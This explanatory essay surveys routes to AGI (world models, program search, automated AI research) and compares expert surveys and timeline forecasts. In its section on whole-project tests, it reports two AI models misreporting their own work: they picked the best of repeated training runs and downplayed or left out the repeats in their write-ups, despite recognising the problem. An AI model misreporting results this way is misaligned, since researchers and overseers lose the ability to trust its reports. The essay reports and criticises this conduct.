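A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An agent with a good world model can try out plans internally, much as a person imagines whether a sofa will fit through a door.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, thinks language models can't get there by predicting words. One of LeCun's arguments is mathematical. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is

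$$(1-e)^n .$$

With $e = 1\%$, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens and almost zero for 1,000. The argument fails if a model can recover from its mistakes. Reasoning models often reach the right answer after many thousands of tokens, so either their error rate per token is tiny or they correct themselves. The formula is still a good description of an agent for which neither is true.

LeCun's proposed design predicts an abstract summary of the future and not every pixel, because nobody can or needs to predict how each leaf on a tree will move. One network, the encoder $E$, turns the present scene $x$ and the later scene $y$ into lists of numbers. Another, the predictor $P$, tries to get from the first list and an action $a$ to the second. Training reduces the error

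$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2 .$$

The encoder can easily make every prediction perfect by turning every scene into the same list, but that list is useless. Researchers therefore have to add something that keeps the lists informative.

In 2025, Meta tested a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2. Meta trained it on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model could then plan how to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded 65 to 80% of the time. This is impressive for so little robot data, but these tasks require far less planning than a week's work.

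It is also unclear whether language models lack world models or just have imperfect ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote its own simulation of a game's patrolling guards and compared its predictions with what happened. LeCun could reply that the game, a grid of coloured cells, is much simpler than a kitchen. The disagreement matters most for robots and least for mathematics or software, where the relevant world is already mostly text.

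#### Surprise as a form of monitoring

An agent that learns by reinforcement already has something that resembles self-monitoring. It keeps a running estimate $V$ of how much reward it will collect, and after each step it calculates an error:

$$\delta = r + V(\text{new state}) - V(\text{old state}) ,$$

where $r$ is any reward it has just received. If an agent expected a 60% chance of success before an action and expects 40% after it, $\delta$ is −0.2, and the agent learns that the action was worse than it thought. This compares predictions about the world with what happened, but it doesn't identify which step in the agent's reasoning was at fault. Silver and Sutton's route could therefore begin without much metacognition.

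In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun described a module called the configurator, which would adjust the other modules for the task at hand. This would perform some metacognitive control, but LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to make these adjustments.

### Combining networks with programs

Chollet and Marcus think neural networks are good at pattern recognition but bad at following exact rules, such as the steps of long division. They propose different ways of combining networks with programs.

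Chollet proposes that systems write a new program for each new task. Searching every possible program is impractical because their number grows exponentially with length. With 100 basic operations, there are $100^8$, or 10 quadrillion, programs of eight steps, and trying them all at a million a second would take over 300 years. If a trained network narrowed each step to the five most promising operations, only 390,625 programs would remain, and the search would take less than half a second. But if those five include the right operation 95% of the time at each step, the search includes the right program only 66% of the time.

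Chollet co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to develop this method. Marcus's proposal in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) relies more on stored knowledge and explicit reasoning about causes, and uses neural networks for perception.

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues described in 2024, is a clear success for hybrids. It pairs a language model with a symbolic program that works out every consequence of the facts it has. When the program gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier method solved 10. But the systems that reached gold-medal level a year later wrote their solutions in ordinary language without a symbolic program, so the separate program was not necessary, at least for school-level competition problems.

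#### What counts as a hybrid

This route has become hard to distinguish from scaling. Chollet suggested in 2024 that OpenAI's o3 seemed to work by searching through programs written in natural language. Marcus argued in 2025 that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated hybrid systems, because both models did better when they could write and run code.

This is partly right, because a model that uses Python combines a network with a symbolic system and performs better as a result. But developers didn't have to design the combination the way Marcus recommended. They trained a large network and gave it a tool that any programmer has. If that counts as a hybrid, almost everyone now agrees with Marcus, and the claim no longer helps researchers decide what to build next. Researchers still dispute whether explicit rules and knowledge must be part of the system's own design, and the evidence that they must has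 weakened.

A system that searches through programs can also monitor itself without introspection. Suppose ten programs fit all the examples of a puzzle. If all ten give the same output for the new case, the system has some reason for confidence. If they give six different outputs, it should ask for another example. The method fails when every program shares a wrong assumption about what the puzzle is, and noticing that takes judgement that the search doesn't supply.

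### Letting AI do the research

AI systems might be able to discover what current systems lack, even if nobody yet knows what that is. This route requires current systems to be good enough at AI research, and requires that such research can find what is missing. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

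#### What the companies measure

In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". Without human intervention, agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

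The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement could also come from researchers learning what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

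In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic tries to estimate the share of its research and development that AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness because models often overrate their work.

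Neither figure shows how much faster research is going. If AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole job goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s} .$$

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the rest would still take 74% of the original time. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole would be 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI similarly argues that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

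METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that the company's score on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

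This is the best evidence that the route has begun to work, but outsiders can't check much of it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. There was also no comparison group, and the index covers well-specified tasks.

#### Tests of whole projects

Two outside studies gave agents an entire research problem, and the agents failed.

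*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time to invent a new way to train a model after pre-training. The test compared their results with a recent method developed by people, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of that method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, and Sol seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

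Fable 5 and Sol both reported better results than they had. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best, which makes a useless method look good. If scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average by luck alone. The models' reasoning shows that they recognised this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

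Newer models that already knew the method did better, but they couldn't carry it out fully and still didn't match its results. A lack of ideas is therefore not the agents' only limitation.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and an additional budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

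The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and solving all but one of the technical problems themselves. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents' research judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on tiny datasets, dropped them too soon, and finished with well over half of the model budget unspent.

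The agents asked another copy of the model to review each draft, and over many rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped a good deal with those of the human experts. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have chosen a better experiment. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the agents had monitoring of a sort and very little control. Even the monitoring is uncertain, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

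Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw nearly all of the same failures.

#### Why the evidence points different ways

The companies' figures can mostly be reconciled with the failed projects because the studies count different things. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, decide whether each result is useful, and fix or discard the results that aren't. Suppose a project has ten parts that each take a person about three hours. An agent that completes each part 46% of the time, with no second tries, would complete all ten in only about one in 2,400 projects. The same agent could save a lot of time if a researcher checked each part and stepped in when it failed.

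Agents' performance also depends on the kind of work, and is best when a program can score each attempt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, after a short prompt, Sol chose the settings and chips for training Luna and ran the training script. This was useful, but someone else had already decided that Luna was worth training. In Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, a reply to a reader expresses great confidence in AI engineering but describes only thin evidence that AI can produce insights that change a field.

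Timing may explain some of the difference. The outside projects mainly used models from mid-2026 or earlier, while OpenAI's figures run to October. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR report from November, found that public models were also improving fast and that their progress was becoming harder to measure. But Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends imply that agents can handle tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in practice.

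Computing power may limit how much better agents can speed up AI research. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a million excellent AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate about this limit rests on weaker data than most people realise. They recommend experiments to settle it, such as giving two similar teams the same agents but different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

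This route depends on metacognition more than the scaling route does. A research agent has to recognise a dead end, tell a real gain from a lucky run and decide when a result is good enough. People can make these judgements for it now, but that takes up their time. OpenAI released a batch of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. If agents produce results much faster than anyone can check them, the speed of checking will limit progress.

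### Which routes can be combined

Several of the routes depend on one another. An agent that learns from years of experience must keep what it learns, so Silver and Sutton's proposal can't work without continual learning. OaK, a design Sutton presented in 2025, requires every part of the system to learn all the time. A large language model could use a world model or program search as a tool to test a plan before acting on it. Automated research could improve any of these routes, most easily where a quick experiment shows whether a change has worked. It could probably find a more efficient training method sooner than a good way for a system to learn a job over a year, because each test of such a way to learn might take a year.

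The main disagreement is over whether to start from human text. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods with plenty of computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton, however, counts text as human knowledge, and argues that a model that begins by imitating it has no goal in the world and no way to learn from the results of its actions. On this view, larger language models are a detour. Supporters of scaling think text gives an agent a head start, because learning the same things from experience alone would take impossibly long. AlphaZero shows that a system can learn chess without that head start. Nobody has shown this for a range of abilities as broad as a language model's, so for now the evidence favours starting from text and adding experience later, as developers already do with reinforcement learning.

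LeCun would also drop text prediction as the foundation, but he disagrees with Silver and Sutton about rewards. He has long argued that a system should learn mostly by observation, as infants seem to, with reinforcement learning as a small addition. A system could combine both, but its builders would still have to decide where most of the computing power goes, and the advocates would each advise them differently.

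## How much experts agree

Headlines about expert opinion on AGI often merge three questions: whether it has already arrived, whether current methods can produce it, and when it will come. A person's answer to one is a poor guide to their answers to the others. Sutskever, for example, said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was over. In July 2026, he wrote of a "coming intelligence explosion" in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The two remarks are compatible because someone can believe that an idea is missing and still expect researchers, or their AI systems, to find it soon.

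### Whether AGI has already arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the best-known early argument that AGI has arrived, pointing to the breadth of language models. They accepted that the models had many flaws, but compared them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although its successors were far better.

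The comparison with ENIAC holds only if AI systems just needed improvement. ENIAC could already do much of what later computers did, only more slowly, but in 2023 it was not clear that a chatbot could do a month of office work at any speed.

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen concluded that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that AI should be compared fairly with people, without bias in favour of human ways of thinking. They argue that a general intelligence needn't be perfect, know everything, resemble a human mind or outdo every human, since no individual person meets all of those conditions.

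Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, made a much looser claim a month later. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." But he also pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. Huang had in mind an agent that makes a simple app that many people use for a few months and then abandon. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The headlines left out this estimate, which comes close to denying that AI can do his job.

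Gary Marcus has answered both written arguments. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) compares the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig with the optimism of the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies to Chen and his co-authors that much of their case rests on benchmarks. Benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, while the original idea of AGI was about generality.

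This objection has weakened since the start of 2026, because AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, whose answers couldn't have leaked as a benchmark's might. The better reasons for doubt are that systems still retain little from one job to the next, and that none of the six models in Epoch AI's study met an employee's standard on any task. ARC Prize also doesn't call near-perfect scores on its tests AGI.

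A defender could accept all of this and reply that a person with severe amnesia still has general intelligence. That seems right, but it also seems that the same person couldn't hold most jobs. So the two sides can agree about every result and still disagree about what to call the systems. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply to the Nature comment, objects that the comment's argument slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and argues that the main problem is the question itself. Both sides could test whether they disagree about more than the name by betting on a result, such as whether a given system can learn an unfamiliar office job in six months. Chen and his co-authors could bet that it can't without contradicting anything they wrote.

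### Whether current methods are enough

The most frequently quoted figure is from a survey in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them in academia, for its March 2025 report on the future of the field.

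The wording makes it uncertain what respondents were rejecting. In early 2025, "current AI approaches" could mean only larger pre-training runs, or it could also include reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. Someone who read it narrowly could answer "very unlikely" and still expect the kind of system that companies were building a year later to succeed.

The survey also came before most of the results that might change people's answers, including the gold-medal performances at the Mathematical Olympiad, the solutions to open problems and the scores on ARC-AGI-3. I expect a repeat survey would find fewer sceptics, but perhaps not a majority of believers, because none of those results shows a system learning a job over months.

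Nobody seems to have repeated the question in 2026, and recent surveys have covered other topics. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People can want that whether or not they think current methods lead to AGI.

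Interviews give a better idea of how opinion divides. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities about AI that improves AI. The researchers agreed that it was possible, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more, since they use stronger models than the public does. They may also have joined those companies because they already believed in the approach, and 25 interviews can't distinguish between the two explanations.

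### When it will come

#### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The wording of a question can greatly change the dates experts forecast. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

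An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The researchers assigned people to the questions at random, so differences between the groups can't explain much of the gap. One likely cause is that the people asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job brings to mind obstacles that people don't think of when asked about "every task".

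Opinions also changed quickly. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly all the same questions as the previous year's survey, but the forecast date for tasks was 13 years earlier and the forecast date for occupations was 48 years earlier.

Even the estimate of "50% by 2047" depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. Suppose half the respondents are certain the date is 2030 and half are certain it is 2100. Averaging the dates gives 2065, while averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance from 2030 until 2100.

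#### Forecasts from 2026

The most detailed early forecasts are from the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the year they thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. The group has changed its dates several times since. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), barely changed the dates.

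The forecasts changed a lot in the next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

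Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. That is a reason to revise the model, but also to doubt the measurement. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3, in which case the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI alone of only 1.24.

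Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods don't provide independent confirmation, because most of them extrapolate recent trends at the same few companies.

Others moved in the same direction that month. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). In a post called "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the shift is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz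 adds that people should have revised their views months earlier, when the companies were already describing the speed-up.

Not everyone has moved that far. In a debate Patel hosted on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The latest date is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The panel predicted when most of its members would agree that a system meeting a strict definition exists. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical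 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |
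| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | the strict definition of AGI | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | the strict definition of AGI | median 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two rows are conditional on it happening before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it does happen by then, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Together, these estimates imply a 50% overall chance by about 2057.

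Some forecasts can't go in a table like this. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post about whether anyone will be able to grade that prediction.

### Why the dates differ

Definitions explain less of the current spread in forecasts than the 2023 survey might suggest. The milestone with the earliest date, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, requires at least as much ability as the panel's milestone, which has the latest date. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the first at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts give the second about a 20% chance by 2039 (25% of 80%). The panel's definition also includes a limit on cost, a requirement that the system be on sale, and a vote. Meeting those conditions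 could take several years, but hardly two decades, so most of this gap must be real disagreement about what will happen.

Timing might explain some of the disagreement, but not much. The panel answered before METR's report and the autumn's mathematical results, but Kokotajlo also lacked the report in August, when he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The panel's answers about METR's time horizon show the disagreement when everyone uses the same definition. The median forecast for when an AI could complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030. By May 2026, the best model had reached about three hours at that success rate. If that figure doubled every seven months, the slower of the two rates METR estimated for its 50% horizon, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. The experts evidently expected the trend to slow down, or didn't trust it.

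Views about a missing ingredient are harder to separate from views about bottlenecks. Nobody has asked one group of people about both and then compared their dates. Someone who expects people to do the research may think a missing ingredient, such as lasting learning, could add decades, because nobody can schedule a discovery. Lifland and colleagues think it would add little time, because they expect automated researchers to find whatever is missing. For them, the dispute is mostly about whether such researchers would speed up the work or spend their time waiting for chips and slow experiments. Erdil has long argued that computing power for experiments is a serious constraint.

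A modest disagreement about how likely an intelligence explosion is can move a median forecast by a decade. Two imaginary forecasters might agree that an explosion would bring AGI by the end of 2029, and that without one, AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the 40 years from 2030 to 2069. If one gives the explosion a 20% chance, that forecaster's median is 2044. If the other gives it 45%, the median is 2033. A headline reporting that experts are 11 years apart would leave out that these two disagree only about one event, and that neither is confident about it.

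As a rough judgement, definitions explain a few years of the gap between the forecasts of the panel and the AI Futures Project, and beliefs about automated research and its bottlenecks explain most of the rest. The missing ingredient matters mainly to people who doubt that AI will find it.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

These surveys polled quite different groups of experts. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about 15% replied. Those with strong opinions about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply. The AAAI's respondents were mostly academics, who often can't see unreleased models. Knowing how to build a neural network also doesn't make someone good at predicting when its consequences will arrive. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes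 a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most, and treats the answers as evidence of their concerns rather than as predictions.

AI company leaders' predictions get far more attention than any survey. According to *AI 2027*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted by April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years. They have better information than almost anyone, but they also need investors to pay for computing power, and Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips. The team behind a survey of AI researchers, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), complained that a few powerful people, some of them heads of AI companies, drown out the wide range of views among researchers.

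A forecaster's incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check the forecast, but doesn't make it wrong. Critics have incentives too, since a writer known for scepticism can lose standing by changing sides. The accuracy of past forecasts is a better guide to reliability than motives are.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

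Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who writes about AI and took part in the panel's forecasts, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

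The panel also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. Its experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. By September it had settled five prominent predictions, and four had failed. The failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

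Five predictions is a small sample, and the Ledger deliberately picks the loudest ones, which are likely to be bold. It also counts predictions that come true a year late as failures. The two records also cover different things. Todd mostly counts test scores and revenue, where forecasters were too cautious, while three of the Ledger's four failures are overly bold predictions about AI taking over people's work. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

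*AI 2027* falls between the two. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. But in November the same group calculated that AI's speedup of research, the measure they think matters most, was five months ahead of the scenario.

The experts' mistakes about mathematics don't show that they are equally wrong about AGI, because the panel's 2050 date is a forecast about jobs, and most occupations lack the quick, reliable checks that mathematics has. But an expert whose mathematics forecast was off by 28 years probably underestimated how fast AI could improve in general, which would have affected their date for jobs too.
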